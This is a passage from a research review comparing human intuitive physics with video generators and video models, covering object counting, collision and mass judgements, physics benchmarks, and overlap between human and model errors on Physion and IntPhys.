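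In one scene, a cue ball rolled towards a rack of six balls, seven in all. Gemini Omni Flash, one of the editors, had already added balls to the rack in the first frames of its output, and the total grew to at least twelve. When the cue ball hit the rack, the purple ball at the front vanished. PWM-WROP kept all seven balls. In another scene, three balls rolled into a tunnel and Gemini Omni Flash produced a fourth.

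Seedance 2.5 made a different kind of mistake with three cups on a turntable. A ball was under the front cup, and half a turn moved that cup to the back. Seedance animated the turn correctly, then lifted the cup that was now at the front and showed the ball under it. The number of balls was right, but the model had kept the ball in the same place instead of under the same cup. The researchers picked these examples because their scenes had a large effect on the ratings, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often.

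### How often objects multiply, vanish or change

In *RoboProbe*, Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026) give the clearest figures for robots. They used five generators to make 761 videos of robots doing tasks such as picking up, pushing and pouring. Two people checked each video for objects that duplicated, appeared from nowhere or vanished, and separately for rigid objects that changed shape or appearance.

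| Generator | Object duplicated, appeared or vanished | Rigid object changed shape or appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 12.6% | 23.7% |
| ABot-PhysWorld | 13.8% | 32.8% |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 30.4% | 46.7% |
| Wan2.2 5B | 56.2% | 57.6% |

The three models with the lowest rates were built for robots and other physical systems, while HunyuanVideo and Wan are general video generators. Even the best model added or lost an object in about one video in eight.

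Cosmos3-Nano did much worse at keeping the number of balls constant in simulated chain reactions. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 90 videos from nine generators, covering four scenes with dominoes, seesaws and boards of pegs. An object's identity or attributes changed in 26 of the videos, and objects duplicated in 10. On both pegboards, Cosmos3-Nano turned one ball into several, many of which then fell fairly naturally, so each ball's motion could look right even though the number of balls was wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that a low error rate on robot tasks may not carry over to other scenes. In a similar example from *VGI-Bench* (2026), a second car appears while the first is driving through a maze.

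Video generators keep the right number of objects more reliably than they keep the same objects. *OPIS* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) listed the objects in 500 starting pictures, about 25 per picture, and checked whether eight video generators preserved them. The generators scored between 85.6 and 93.5 out of 100 for presence, and between 28.1 and 36.9 for identity.

The identity scores exaggerate how often objects change, because one badly changed object gives the whole frame a score of zero. About half of the frames failed this way, which is what would happen if each frame showed 25 objects and each object had an independent 3% chance of failing. However, the presence score is just as strict, since one missing or extra object also gives a frame zero, and only about a tenth of frames failed it. The gap between number and identity is therefore probably real, although the identity score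 relies on an automatic comparison of appearance, which agreed with human reviewers in 86% of the cases they checked. The gap also resembles the order in which infants seem to acquire these abilities.

Researchers have less evidence on whether generators conserve amounts. In *WorldModelBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), 14 older generators passed a check called "conservation of mass" in 25% to 88% of their videos, but voters judged whether objects deformed irregularly, not whether the amount of anything changed. *RoboProbe* includes pouring tasks, but none of its five checks measures how much liquid reaches the cup. Conservation of momentum and energy is a separate problem. In *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), no generator scored above 30 out of 100 for mechanics and conservation laws.

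### Wrong judgements and wrong pictures

A child who says that the longer row has more counters has not changed the counters and can count them again. But a generator's mistake becomes part of the scene it is producing. If the rack grows to twelve balls in one frame and the model computes the next frames from that one, the extra balls can take part in the collision.

Some of this contrast comes from differences between the tests. Piaget's experimenter moves the counters, so the child never has to produce the final scene, whereas the generator must produce every frame without a real table to check it against. A fairer comparison would look at what people add or leave out when they imagine the scene themselves.

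Experiments on collapsing towers and partial simulation suggest that people lose track of objects in such tasks. But people who leave the cannonball out of a simulation still know it is there, and include it when the question mentions it. Leaving an object out of a simulation is therefore weak evidence that a person believes it is gone.

The same caution applies to generators, because a network may represent seven balls and still draw twelve. WROP and *RoboProbe* examine only the finished video, so they can't distinguish a wrong count inside the network from a mistake in drawing. The belief probe for latent models tested only whether a single ball was present, not whether the model could keep count of several.

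## What do people and models get wrong about collisions and mass?

Counting the balls after a collision is easier than checking their speeds, because the correct speeds depend on mass. People who watch two objects collide can judge from their speeds which is heavier. A video generator instead has to produce motion that fits the objects' apparent masses.

### One collision in numbers

Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths (2013), in *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects*, give the equations for a head-on impact. If ball A moves at velocity u towards a stationary ball B, their velocities afterwards are

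$$v_A = \frac{m_A - e\,m_B}{m_A + m_B}\,u, \qquad v_B = \frac{(1+e)\,m_A}{m_A + m_B}\,u$$

where m stands for mass and e is the coefficient of restitution, the speed at which the balls separate divided by the speed at which they approached. It is 1 in a perfectly elastic collision, which billiard balls come close to, and 0 when the objects move on together, like lumps of wet clay.

Suppose a 4 kg ball moving at 3 metres a second hits a 5 kg ball at rest, and the coefficient of restitution, e, is 0.5. The first ball continues at 0.5 metres a second and the second leaves at 2. Total momentum is 12 kg m/s before and after, but kinetic energy falls from 18 joules to 10.5. The lost 7.5 joules go into heating and deforming the balls. If e were 1, the first ball would bounce back at 0.33 metres a second, the second would leave at 2.67, and no kinetic energy would be lost.

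Anyone who knew all three velocities could compare the masses without knowing e. Because momentum stays constant, ball A is heavier only if v_A + v_B is greater than u. In the example where e is 0.5, the sum is 2.5 and u is 3, so B is heavier.

### Seeing one object launch another

The psychologist Albert Michotte showed people animations in which one square moved up to a stationary square and stopped, and the second square then moved off. Observers had a strong, immediate impression that the first square had launched the second. A long pause at contact or a wide gap between the squares destroyed the impression, as expected from physics.

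However, the impression was weak when the second square left faster than the first had arrived, even though the first square then had a greater effect. Michotte took such mismatches as evidence that people don't learn to see causes from experience with real collisions. But according to the equations for collisions, a stationary object can leave faster than the striker arrived only if the striker is heavier and the collision is bouncy enough, and it can never reach twice the striker's speed. A fast departure is therefore some evidence that the second square moved by itself, which could explain the weak impression. Sanborn and colleagues report that one model, with a single set of parameters, fits people's judgements of both causation and mass.

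### Which ball is heavier?

In 1982, James Todd and William Warren asked people to compare the masses of two objects after one had run into the other. People answered accurately when the moving object was heavier. When the stationary object was heavier, they often still judged the moving one to be heavier, an error that psychologists call the motor object bias. In another experiment, people were less accurate when the collision was less bouncy, although the correct rule doesn't depend on bounciness.

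David Gilden and Dennis Proffitt proposed in 1989 that people use two simple cues to judge which object is heavier. An object that moves faster after the impact seems lighter, and so does an object that ricochets. In the example above, the 5 kg ball leaves at 2 metres a second and the 4 kg ball at 0.5, so the speed cue makes the 4 kg ball seem heavier. The 4 kg ball doesn't bounce back, so the ricochet cue can't correct the mistake. The ricochet cue helps only when the stationary object is heavy enough to send the other one backwards.

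Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths derive the same bias from correct physics. In their account, which they call "noisy Newton", people see speeds imprecisely and combine what they see with what they expect:

$$P(\text{masses} \mid \text{seen speeds}) \propto P(\text{seen speeds} \mid \text{masses})\,P(\text{masses})$$

The first term on the right comes from the collision equations plus visual noise. The model also assumes that people expect slow motion more than fast motion, and that this expectation lowers their estimate of the incoming speed more than their estimate of the sum of the two final velocities. Suppose a viewer sees the 4 kg ball arrive at 2.4 metres a second instead of 3, but judges both final velocities correctly. Their sum, 2.5, is greater than the perceived incoming speed, so a viewer who applies the correct rule wrongly concludes that the 4 kg ball is heavier.

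### Testing the noisy-perception account

Both explanations predict the usual bias, so *Testing Bayesian and heuristic predictions of mass judgments of colliding objects* (Sanborn, 2014) examined a case where their predictions differ. Sanborn showed 42 people collisions between two squares, one of which sometimes vanished at the moment of contact. If the striking square vanishes, nobody can compare the final speeds or see a ricochet, so people who rely on those cues would have to guess. With the striking square gone, participants chose the heavier square 62% of the time in one version of the display and 68% in the other.

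The noisy-perception account also predicted people's mistakes. A bouncier collision sends the struck square off faster but leaves the striker with less forward speed. In bouncy collisions, people should therefore choose the striker as the heavier square more often if they see only the struck square afterwards, and less often if they see only the striker. Both effects appeared, with shifts of 21 to 29 percentage points. People wrongly chose the striker about 85% of the time when the masses were in the ratio 4 to 5, the collision was fully elastic and they saw only the struck square afterwards.

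This is good evidence against the two cues in their simplest form, but it doesn't show that people use Newton's rules. A plain weighted sum of the three velocities also reproduced the main results. The best-fitting weights were 0.85 and 0.78 for the final velocities and only −0.10 for the incoming one, whereas the correct rule gives all three weights the same size. People therefore behaved as if they almost ignored the incoming speed. Sanborn adds that people could be using memories of past collisions instead of the equations, which would make their judgements more like the case-based generalisation of video models. Earlier experiments had found a stronger bias in less bouncy collisions, but this did not happen when both squares stayed visible, a result that fits neither theory.

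Visual noise alone also doesn't explain how people predict an object's path. In *Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics*, people predicted where an object would go as it moved and bounced out of sight. The paper reports that simple cues couldn't account for their answers, and that a good model needed both noise in the motion itself and an expectation about where objects tend to end up. Each addition makes the model more realistic but also gives it more ways to fit errors after the fact.

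Vicovaro instead draws on his idea about the experience of pushing and kicking. He thinks people treat the moving object in a collision as the agent and the stationary one as something that merely resists. When asked about the forces involved, people tend to report the force of the moving object on the stationary one and neglect the equal force in the opposite direction. Showing them realistic spheres that seem to be made of a particular material reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

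As with the pendulum, people may do better when they act. *Intuitive physical reasoning about objects' masses transfers to a visuomotor decision task* reports that people used their inferences about mass in an action task in a way consistent with Newtonian physics. In another study that Vicovaro reviews, people used a correct model when they propelled real pucks of different masses in virtual reality, but a simpler rule when they pressed keys at a screen.

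### The belief that heavier objects fall faster

Without air, all objects fall with the same acceleration. Yet many people, including university physics students, expect a heavier object to fall faster, and children hold this belief by age five or six. Vicovaro reports that the belief persists when people predict the fall of real objects they can handle.

Mass also affects which falling speeds look natural to people. In one experiment, people watched life-size simulations of spheres falling about two metres. They accepted impossibly high speeds as natural for a wooden sphere and impossibly low speeds for a polystyrene one. Air resistance slows light objects slightly more, but the spheres' mass still affected people's ratings when the animation included air resistance.

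People expect a wooden ball to fall faster than a polystyrene one. Noisy perception doesn't explain this, because it would make their estimates of speed less precise without favoring either material. Vicovaro proposes that people feel a heavier ball press harder on the hand holding it and take this force as a sign of how fast the ball will fall. But when they have to catch a falling sphere, they close their hand at the right moment whatever its mass.

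### Principia

It is hard to tell from a video whether a single generated block slides down a ramp with the right acceleration, because the friction and the scale of the scene are unknown. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this problem by putting two objects in each scene and checking a relation that must hold between their motions. Their test covers eight phenomena:

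| Phenomenon | What differs between the two sides | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Height of the drop | Fall time squared is proportional to height |
| Restitution | Height of the drop | Both balls bounce to the same fraction of their starting height |
| Friction | Mass of a sliding block | Both blocks arrive together |
| Rotational inertia | Solid or hollow cylinder | The hollow one rolls down more slowly, by a known ratio |
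| Projectile motion | Height of release on a ramp | The ball released higher lands farther away |
| Momentum | Height of a ball's release, or mass of the block it hits | The faster ball pushes its block farther, or the lighter block travels farther |
| Pendulum | Length | The time for a swing is proportional to the square root of length |
| Spring | Mass of the hanging block | The stretch is proportional to mass |

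The researchers recorded 401 real scenes and edited some of the pictures to make 529 in all. They gave each generator the first frame and a description, and tracked the objects in the resulting clips. For most of the phenomena, they computed a quantity F for each object that should be the same for both, such as a block's arrival time. The consistency score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{|F_1| + |F_2|}$$

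If two blocks that should arrive together take 1 second and 1.5 seconds, the score is 0.8. It drops to 0.5 only when one takes three times as long as the other. For momentum and projectile motion, the score is the share of scenes in which the object that should go farther does. A clip gets zero if it fails a check for basic motion, for example if a ball hovers instead of falling.

None of the six generators scored above 0.42 overall, although all scored around 0.8 on VBench, a widely used test of visual quality. The table gives the four results most relevant to collisions and mass, with real videos' scores for comparison.

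| Generator | Restitution | Momentum | Gravity | Friction | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-14B | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Cosmos-2.5-14B | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Cosmos-2.5-2B | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
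| Real videos | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | – |

The video generators score by far the worst on momentum, with scores near zero. A generator that pushed the two blocks by random amounts would get right which one moves farther about half the time, so random errors in distance alone can't explain these scores. In the published examples, Veo moved both blocks equally far, and in the Cosmos clips the balls jumped onto the blocks. The generators often failed to show a proper push at all, which is a different error from showing one but getting the effect of mass wrong.

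The high friction scores don't show that the generators get the physics right, because a generator that moved both blocks in lockstep would score 1 even if their acceleration were wrong. Lockstep motion would also score about 0.93 on rotational inertia with a thin-walled hollow cylinder, because the correct arrival times are close together. Gemini Omni Flash did best on these two phenomena, but scored 0.30 on gravity and 0.28 on restitution, where the balls have to move differently.

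Wan's larger version was better than its smaller one at restitution, gravity and friction, but slightly worse at momentum. Thozhiyoor and colleagues also asked four vision-language models to judge whether clips obeyed the relations. The best model was right 66% of the time, and the other three were right between 50% and 55% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

### How fast do generated balls fall?

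The *Principia* gravity score compares two balls, so it doesn't show whether both fall too fast or too slowly. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, measured how fast a ball falls. The researchers gave generators pictures of a ball at a known height h, measured the time t it took to fall, and calculated gravity as 2h/t². Most of the values were far too low. Wan 5B averaged 1.81 metres per second squared instead of 9.81, so a ball dropped from 2 metres would take about 1.5 seconds to land instead of 0.64.

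Slow motion can explain only part of the error in the clips. Speeding up each model's clips by a fixed factor brought the average closer to the true value for several models, but individual clips still varied widely. When two identical balls fell from different heights in the same clip, the higher ball often took longer than the lower one to cover the same distance, which changing the playback speed can't fix.

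In Khanbayov and Kurban's tests, however, CogVideoX sometimes made objects fall faster than they would on Earth. A generator's typical error may therefore depend on the scene and the measurement method as well as on the model.

### Vehicle collisions

Crashes are a harder case because the vehicles also turn, and the camera may be moving. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, built a test called CrashTwin from simulated crashes and real crash videos. They had eight generators continue such scenes, reconstructed the vehicles' paths in three dimensions, and compared their motion in the quarter-second before and after impact. The momentum error is

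$$J_p = \frac{\lVert p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}} \rVert}{\sum_i m_i \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

where p is the total momentum of both vehicles and the sum uses their speeds before the impact. A second score measures any gain in energy of motion, as a share of the energy before impact. Real crashes lose such energy, so any gain is an error.

The generators' average momentum errors ranged from 0.68 to 0.96, and their energy scores from 0.60 to 0.95. The original crash videos, measured the same way, scored 0.31 and 0.25. Much of the error in the original videos' scores comes from the reconstruction. For a set of simulated crashes, the simulator's records gave a momentum error of 0.08 and no energy gain, but the reconstruction from video gave a momentum error of 0.27 and an energy score of 0.21.

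A clip in which the vehicles never touch automatically gets 1 on both scores, so an average of 0.95 could mean that most of the vehicles missed each other, rather than collided and gained energy. Chen and colleagues also describe some real collision errors. In a Veo 3.1 clip, two vehicles almost stop at impact and then speed up again. In a Hailuo 2.3 clip, a truck suddenly lines up with the car it has hit, and its sideways momentum vanishes.

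People seem to notice some of these errors. Ten graduate students chose the more physically reasonable clip from each pair, and their choices agreed better with the physical measurements than with the usual visual quality scores. Further training on crashes reduced one Cosmos model's momentum error from 0.89 to 0.65 and its energy score from 0.86 to 0.55. Both values are still about twice those of the original videos.

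### When one law's outcome starts the next

A robot often has to predict a chain of events, such as an object sliding down a ramp and hitting another at the bottom. Suppose the 4 kg ball from the worked example should reach the bottom at 3 metres a second, but a model predicts 2.4. Even if the model then calculates the collision correctly, it will predict that the balls leave at 0.4 and 1.6 metres a second instead of 0.5 and 2.

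*Apple-π* (2026) has 400 mechanics videos, including some in which an object slides down a slope and becomes a projectile, and others in which it moves around a curved track and then collides. It also tests single laws separately, including those for elastic, partly elastic and fully inelastic collisions. Labels on the first frame give the masses, speeds and other quantities, so the model doesn't have to estimate them.

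Four of the five video generators scored lower on the chained scenes than on the collision scenes. Seedance 2.0, the best of the five, fell from 0.51 to 0.39, and Veo 3.1 from 0.31 to 0.24. The fifth, a version of Wan trained on reasoning tasks, scored 0.38 on the collision scenes and 0.39 on the chained scenes.

Each of these figures averages scores on five tasks: copying the labels, picking out the objects, choosing the right formula, showing the scene at one later moment, and generating the full motion. They are therefore not shares of correct collisions. The chained scenes may be harder partly because there is more to read and locate. *Apple-π* also reports a separate score for generating the full motion, on which Seedance reached only 0.32 across all scenes. Some errors began before the model had to apply any physics. In one example, the model copied the arrow for the starting velocity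 correctly but moved the object in the wrong direction.

### Do people and generators make the same errors?

No test so far shows whether heavy objects fall faster than light ones in generated scenes, as many people expect them to in real life. The 2025 gravity study used identical balls, so it couldn't reveal an effect of mass. *Principia*'s friction scenes use blocks of different mass, but a heavy block that arrives too early lowers the score just as much as one that arrives too late, and the published results don't show which block usually arrived first.

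A matched test would give people and generators the same picture of a wooden and a polystyrene sphere of equal size at the same height. People would predict which sphere lands first, and generators would continue the scene. Researchers would record the landing order and the time gap. They would need to allow for air resistance, since the wooden sphere could correctly land slightly ahead.

The slow falls in generated videos only loosely resemble one human error. People accept a fall that is too slow when the sphere looks light and one that is too fast when it looks heavy. In the generated videos, ordinary sports balls fell too slowly on average, and the study didn't compare light balls with heavy ones.

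People and generators have been given different collision tasks. People watched a complete collision and inferred the masses, while generators had to produce the motion from a picture. The vision-language models in *Principia* judged whether a collision looked right, but they weren't asked which object was heavier. *Principia* also combines scenes with different release heights and scenes with different block masses into one momentum score, so we can't tell from the score whether generators underestimate the effect of the struck object's mass. Showing vision-language models Sanborn's animations of colliding squares and asking which square is heavier would directly test whether they share the motor object bias.

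## Do people and models fail on the same cases?

If a person and a model each correctly answer 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions about what some objects will do next, they may have missed the same 25 questions or completely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, argue that two systems can only be using the same method if they tend to make errors on the same items, although shared errors don't prove a shared method. They tested image-recognition networks on three kinds of altered picture. The networks' errors overlapped with each other even more than people's did, but for two of the three kinds, the overlap between networks' and people's errors was close to chance.

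### Equal scores on Physion

*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the cases where people and models fail at physical prediction. It uses 1,200 simulated videos from *Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021), 150 for each of eight kinds of scene. About 100 people had watched the first 1.5 seconds of each video and judged whether two particular objects would touch by the time everything came to rest. In half of the videos, they do.

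The researchers tested V-JEPA 2, VideoMAEv2 and DINOv2, an image model that processes each frame separately. They trained eight readouts, which are probes that answer yes or no, on top of each frozen encoder. Each readout began from a different random start and trained on about 8,000 labelled videos of the same eight kinds.

V-JEPA 2's readouts were right 73.2% of the time on average, and people 74.2%. The majority answer of the eight readouts differed from the majority answer of the raters on 26.4% of the videos. When the researchers split the raters into two random halves, the majority answers of the two halves differed on only 4.8%.

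Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects a rate of agreement for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The majority answers of V-JEPA 2 and the raters matched on 73.6% of the videos. Two groups that each say "yes" about half the time would agree on about half the videos by chance, and here p_e is about 0.49. So κ is about (0.736 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.48. Between the two halves of the raters, κ is 0.91.

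Geirhos and colleagues calculate chance agreement from how often each side is right. Two sides that are right 73% and 74% of the time would agree on 61% of yes-or-no questions even if their errors were unrelated, because both would usually be right. With this baseline, κ falls to about 0.32 for V-JEPA 2 and 0.28 for the other two models, while κ between the two halves of the raters stays above 0.8. V-JEPA 2 is therefore only slightly closer to people than the other two models, and even that difference may be noise. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) concludes that the measure isn't stable enough to separate models from each other, though the gap between people and machines is probably real. Newer image models show the gap too, with *LAION-C* (2025) reporting values between 0.15 and 0.45.

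People and models make some of the same errors. Of the videos that either the human majority or a model's majority got wrong, both got 26% wrong on average. For two models, the figure is 41%. The overlap would be about 15% if the errors were unrelated, so some videos seem to be hard for both.

### Where the scores differ

| Scene | V-JEPA 2 | VideoMAEv2 | DINOv2 | People | V-JEPA 2 minus people |
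|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked objects | 75.6% | 72.7% | 60.7% | 63.8% | +11.8 |
| Containers | 80.8% | 73.4% | 72.2% | 76.0% | +4.8 |
| Towers | 80.3% | 75.8% | 72.2% | 75.5% | +4.8 |
| Collisions | 83.8% | 77.8% | 70.6% | 80.3% | +3.5 |
| Falling objects | 69.7% | 66.4% | 66.2% | 74.0% | −4.3 |
| Draped cloth | 60.9% | 55.5% | 61.1% | 67.7% | −6.8 |
| Dominoes | 58.2% | 44.8% | 57.5% | 68.7% | −10.5 |
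| Rolling or sliding | 75.9% | 74.8% | 74.6% | 87.7% | −11.8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that models do well when the layout of the scene decides the outcome, and badly when one event has to trigger another. The domino scores fit this idea, but the scores for linked objects, such as a ring attached to a post, fit it less well. DINOv2, which doesn't process motion, scored 15 points below V-JEPA 2 on linked objects, so the layout alone doesn't seem to be enough to predict the outcome. Li and colleagues draw no conclusion about mechanism from the rolling scenes, because some of the videos with ledges depend on details of the rendering.

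To find the source of the disagreements, the researchers measured 66 features of the scene before the video stops and 23 features of what happens afterwards. The earlier features didn't predict where people and models would disagree, but the later ones did moderately well (R² = 0.29). This would make sense if people and models differ mainly in how they predict the unseen part. But the later features are also related to the correct answer, as the researchers acknowledge, so the result is only suggestive. Disagreement also fell to 10.5% in videos that stopped after the contact, but there were only about 38 of these, so the figure represents four disagreements.

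### How unusual is the model's disagreement?

Comparing 26.4% with 4.8% makes the models look less like people than they are, because a majority vote hides disagreement within a group. If 70% of raters say "yes" to a video, two random raters will agree only 58% of the time, but two groups of 50 will almost always reach the same majority.

The published figures allow a fairer comparison. On videos where fewer than half of the raters were right, the average rater was right 30.7% of the time and so sided with the mistaken majority 69.3% of the time. If s is the share of such videos, the average rater agrees with the majority on this fraction of all videos:

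$$0.742 + (0.693 - 0.307)\,s$$

Bear and colleagues' breakdown of difficulty puts s between 0.10 and 0.32. A typical person therefore disagrees with the human majority on between 13% and 22% of videos, compared with 26.4% for V-JEPA 2. The model still disagrees more often than a typical person does, but the gap is much smaller than the original comparison implies.

*HumanVQA* (2026) compares people and models on questions about pictures, and its results depend on how much time people had. One person's agreement with the other participants (κ) was 0.51 and 0.63 when people could take their time, and 0.37 and 0.39 when they saw the picture only briefly. The best models reached about 0.4, so they were less like people than people were like each other, but only in the conditions without time pressure.

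The way Li and colleagues tested the models may also explain some of the difference. People had ten practice videos, while the readouts were trained on about 1,000 labelled videos of each kind. V-JEPA 2's readouts were right on 90.6% of their training videos, far more than on new ones, so they had partly fitted details of the training set. The readouts also only had to find something in the opening frames that correlated with the right answer, so V-JEPA 2 never had to predict the rest of a video. The researchers note that a model may contain something like a simulation that this kind of test doesn't detect.

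They also report that the models were confident while people were split about three times as often as the reverse. A model counted as confident when its eight readouts agreed. Since those readouts share an encoder and a set of training videos, we expect them to agree more often than 100 different people do.

### Videos that fool most people

On the videos that most people got wrong, people scored 30.7% and V-JEPA 2 scored 50.4%, which is about what guessing would achieve. Li and colleagues selected these videos because people had got them wrong, so guessing would also have beaten people by nearly 20 points. They don't treat V-JEPA 2's lead as a sign of better reasoning. Its score does suggest that it doesn't share people's mistakes on these videos, since a model that did would have scored well below 50%.

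Bear and colleagues found that in many of the videos that fool people, something blocks the view, or an object is close to falling and a slight change at the start would reverse the outcome. People may have correctly judged how most similar scenes would end, but these ones ended differently. Some models in the 2021 study received the exact position of every object instead of a video. The best of these matched people's overall accuracy, but their answers on the videos that fool people were unrelated to people's answers. The researchers suggest that adding noise to these models would make their errors more like people's, as the noisy-simulation theory of human judgement would predict.

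### Hidden properties in Physion++

*Physion++* (Tung, Ding and colleagues, 2023) made the task harder by having the outcome depend on an object's mass, friction, bounciness or softness, which a single picture can't show. Each video first shows the object moving or colliding so that the viewer can learn the relevant property. The viewer then predicts whether two objects will touch. People were right about 60% of the time. The average answers of two halves of the participants correlated at 0.37, while no model's answers correlated with people's at more than 0.12. Most models also did no better with the informative part of the video than without it.

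V-JEPA 2 does much better than those older models. Li and colleagues report that it was right on 70.4% of the *Physion++* videos but disagreed with the human majority on 50.1% of them. If the model's errors were unrelated to people's, the two would disagree on about 46% of the videos, so these results don't suggest that the model and people find the same videos hard.

The human data in this comparison are weak. Tung and colleagues showed each participant only 32 videos, so each video had about eight raters. Another eight people might well have reached a different majority on many of the videos. Li and colleagues used a somewhat different procedure from their main test and present the result only as supporting evidence.

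### Why IntPhys seems to show the opposite

Garrido and colleagues found a high correlation between the errors of people and V-JEPA on IntPhys. *IntPhys 2019*, by Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), describes the test, which covers three principles: objects continue to exist, keep their shape and move along connected paths. Each principle has 18 conditions, which vary in whether a screen hides the event, how the objects move and how many there are. Garrido and colleagues found that both people and V-JEPA were less accurate in the conditions where a screen hid the impossible event. Among those conditions, V-JEPA tended to score higher where people did.

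This is consistent with the *Physion* result, because a correlation between conditions is only weak evidence that people and models fail on the same videos. Suppose people and a model both get 90 of 100 videos right when the event is visible and 70 of 100 when it is hidden. Their scores match in both conditions, but if their errors on the hidden events are unrelated, both will get the same video wrong in only about nine of the 30 cases where each fails.

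*Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018) found a similar split in object recognition. Neural networks tended to confuse the same kinds of object as people, but the individual pictures that were hard for the networks weren't the ones that were hard for people. The *Physion* data show a hint of the same split. V-JEPA 2's scores for the eight kinds of scene correlate with people's at about 0.5, compared with 0.38 for the difficulty of single videos, though eight scores are too few to conclude much from the difference.

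The tasks also differ. In IntPhys, viewers see the whole event and judge whether it was possible, while in *Physion* the video stops early and they predict what will happen. A screen hides information from every viewer, so events behind it should be harder to judge whatever method the viewer uses. *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (2020) supports this explanation. It tested a model of a quite different design, which works with the outlines of objects and their depth, and found that jumps from one place to another behind a screen were especially hard to detect. People's scores followed the same pattern. The correlation on IntPhys may therefore come more from the difficulty of the conditions than from a method that V-JEPA and people share. V-JEPA may also have used the faint image noise in the original clips, which people are unlikely to notice.

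### What people expect and what generators show

Both of these comparisons ask a model for a judgement. In *Foresight at the Event Boundary*, Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026) instead asked people and video generators to continue the same real scenes. They filmed a ball, a cube and a spinning top as each fell, and cut the recordings at the moment of release or impact. Fifteen people saw the last frame and a description that didn't reveal the outcome, then wrote what they expected to happen next and drew the object's path. Six generators continued the clip.

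The table shows how often each generator released the object at all, and what share of people predicted the first event that it produced.

| Source of the continuation | Release shown | People who predicted its first event, after release | People who predicted its first event, after impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recording | – | 61% | 47% |
| Veo 3.1 | 95.8% | 52% | 30% |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 95.8% | 47% | 24% |
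| Cosmos3-Nano | 33.3% | 34% | 39% |
| PhyWorld | 33.3% | 12% | 11% |
| MAGI-1 | 2.1% | 12% | 14% |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 0% | 1% | 17% |

The researchers counted only the first event each person mentioned, so the 61% doesn't measure people's accuracy. One person may write "it falls" and another "it hits the table" while imagining the same sequence. The 1% is more informative, because Cosmos-Predict2.5 usually left the object hanging in place after the release, and almost nobody expected that.

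Other generators' failures would be just as hard to anticipate. The object typically started to fall 1.73 seconds into Runway's clips and 0.94 seconds into Veo's, though the fall then took about as long as a real one. Both models received only one frame, which may explain part of the delay. In 17 of the clips that began at impact, Veo showed the object being released again instead of what followed the collision.

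When a generator did show a fall, its path could be more accurate than the ones people drew. Veo produced a measurable path in seven of the 11 release scenes. These paths were typically 0.40 object sizes from the recorded path, compared with 0.75 for people's drawings. Veo's figure excludes the other four scenes, whereas people drew a path for every scene.

### Shared, different and untested failures

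The table below compares the failures of people and models. "Shared" and "different" refer to results from the same or closely matched material. "Untested" means people and models haven't had a matching test in the studies discussed so far.

| Failure pattern | People | Models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing an impossible event behind a screen | More errors than for visible events | More errors for V-JEPA too | Shared, by condition |
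| Errors on particular *Physion* videos | Raters mostly miss the same videos | Models overlap more with each other than with people | Mostly different |
| Contact between linked objects | Their hardest *Physion* scenes | V-JEPA 2 does 12 points better | Different |
| Chains of dominoes | 69% correct | 45% to 58% correct | Different |
| Leaving a released object in the air | Almost nobody predicts it | Common in some generators | Different |
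| Losing track of objects during long occlusions | Rare in IntPhys 2 | Video prediction models score near chance | Different |
| Misjudging whether an amount has changed | Rare in adults; young children often see a change where there is none | Many vision-language models miss real changes | Different |
| Adding, losing or swapping objects while continuing a scene | People may leave objects out of a mental simulation | Generators visibly do all three | Untested |
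| Errors on unfamiliar motion | More errors when no familiar case comes to mind | Large errors beyond the training speeds | Untested |
| Drawing a curved path out of a curved tube | Common | No matching test | Untested |
| Judging the moving object in a collision to be heavier | Common | No matching test | Untested |
| Expecting heavier objects to fall faster | Common | No matching test | Untested |

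The untested rows include the best-known human errors, so it is too early to say whether models avoid these errors or have learned them from video.

### Can a supervisor foresee the model's errors?

The *Physion* results suggest that how hard a scene looks to a person is an unreliable guide to whether a model will predict it correctly. People find rolling objects the easiest of the eight kinds of scene, but V-JEPA 2 gets about a quarter of those videos wrong. A person supervising a robot will probably be most careful when a scene looks hard, and so would tend to check its predictions about rolling objects less carefully.

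Experience with people could also lead a supervisor to expect too much of a model that does well on one task. Mitko, Navarro-Cebrián and colleagues (2023), in *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics*, gave people five tasks, including predicting how a tower would fall and judging which of two canisters was heavier. Those who did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with correlations between about 0.2 and 0.5. It is therefore reasonable to expect a person who judges towers well to judge other scenes well too. The same expectation would be wrong for V-JEPA 2, which is better than people at towers but not far above guessing with dominoes.

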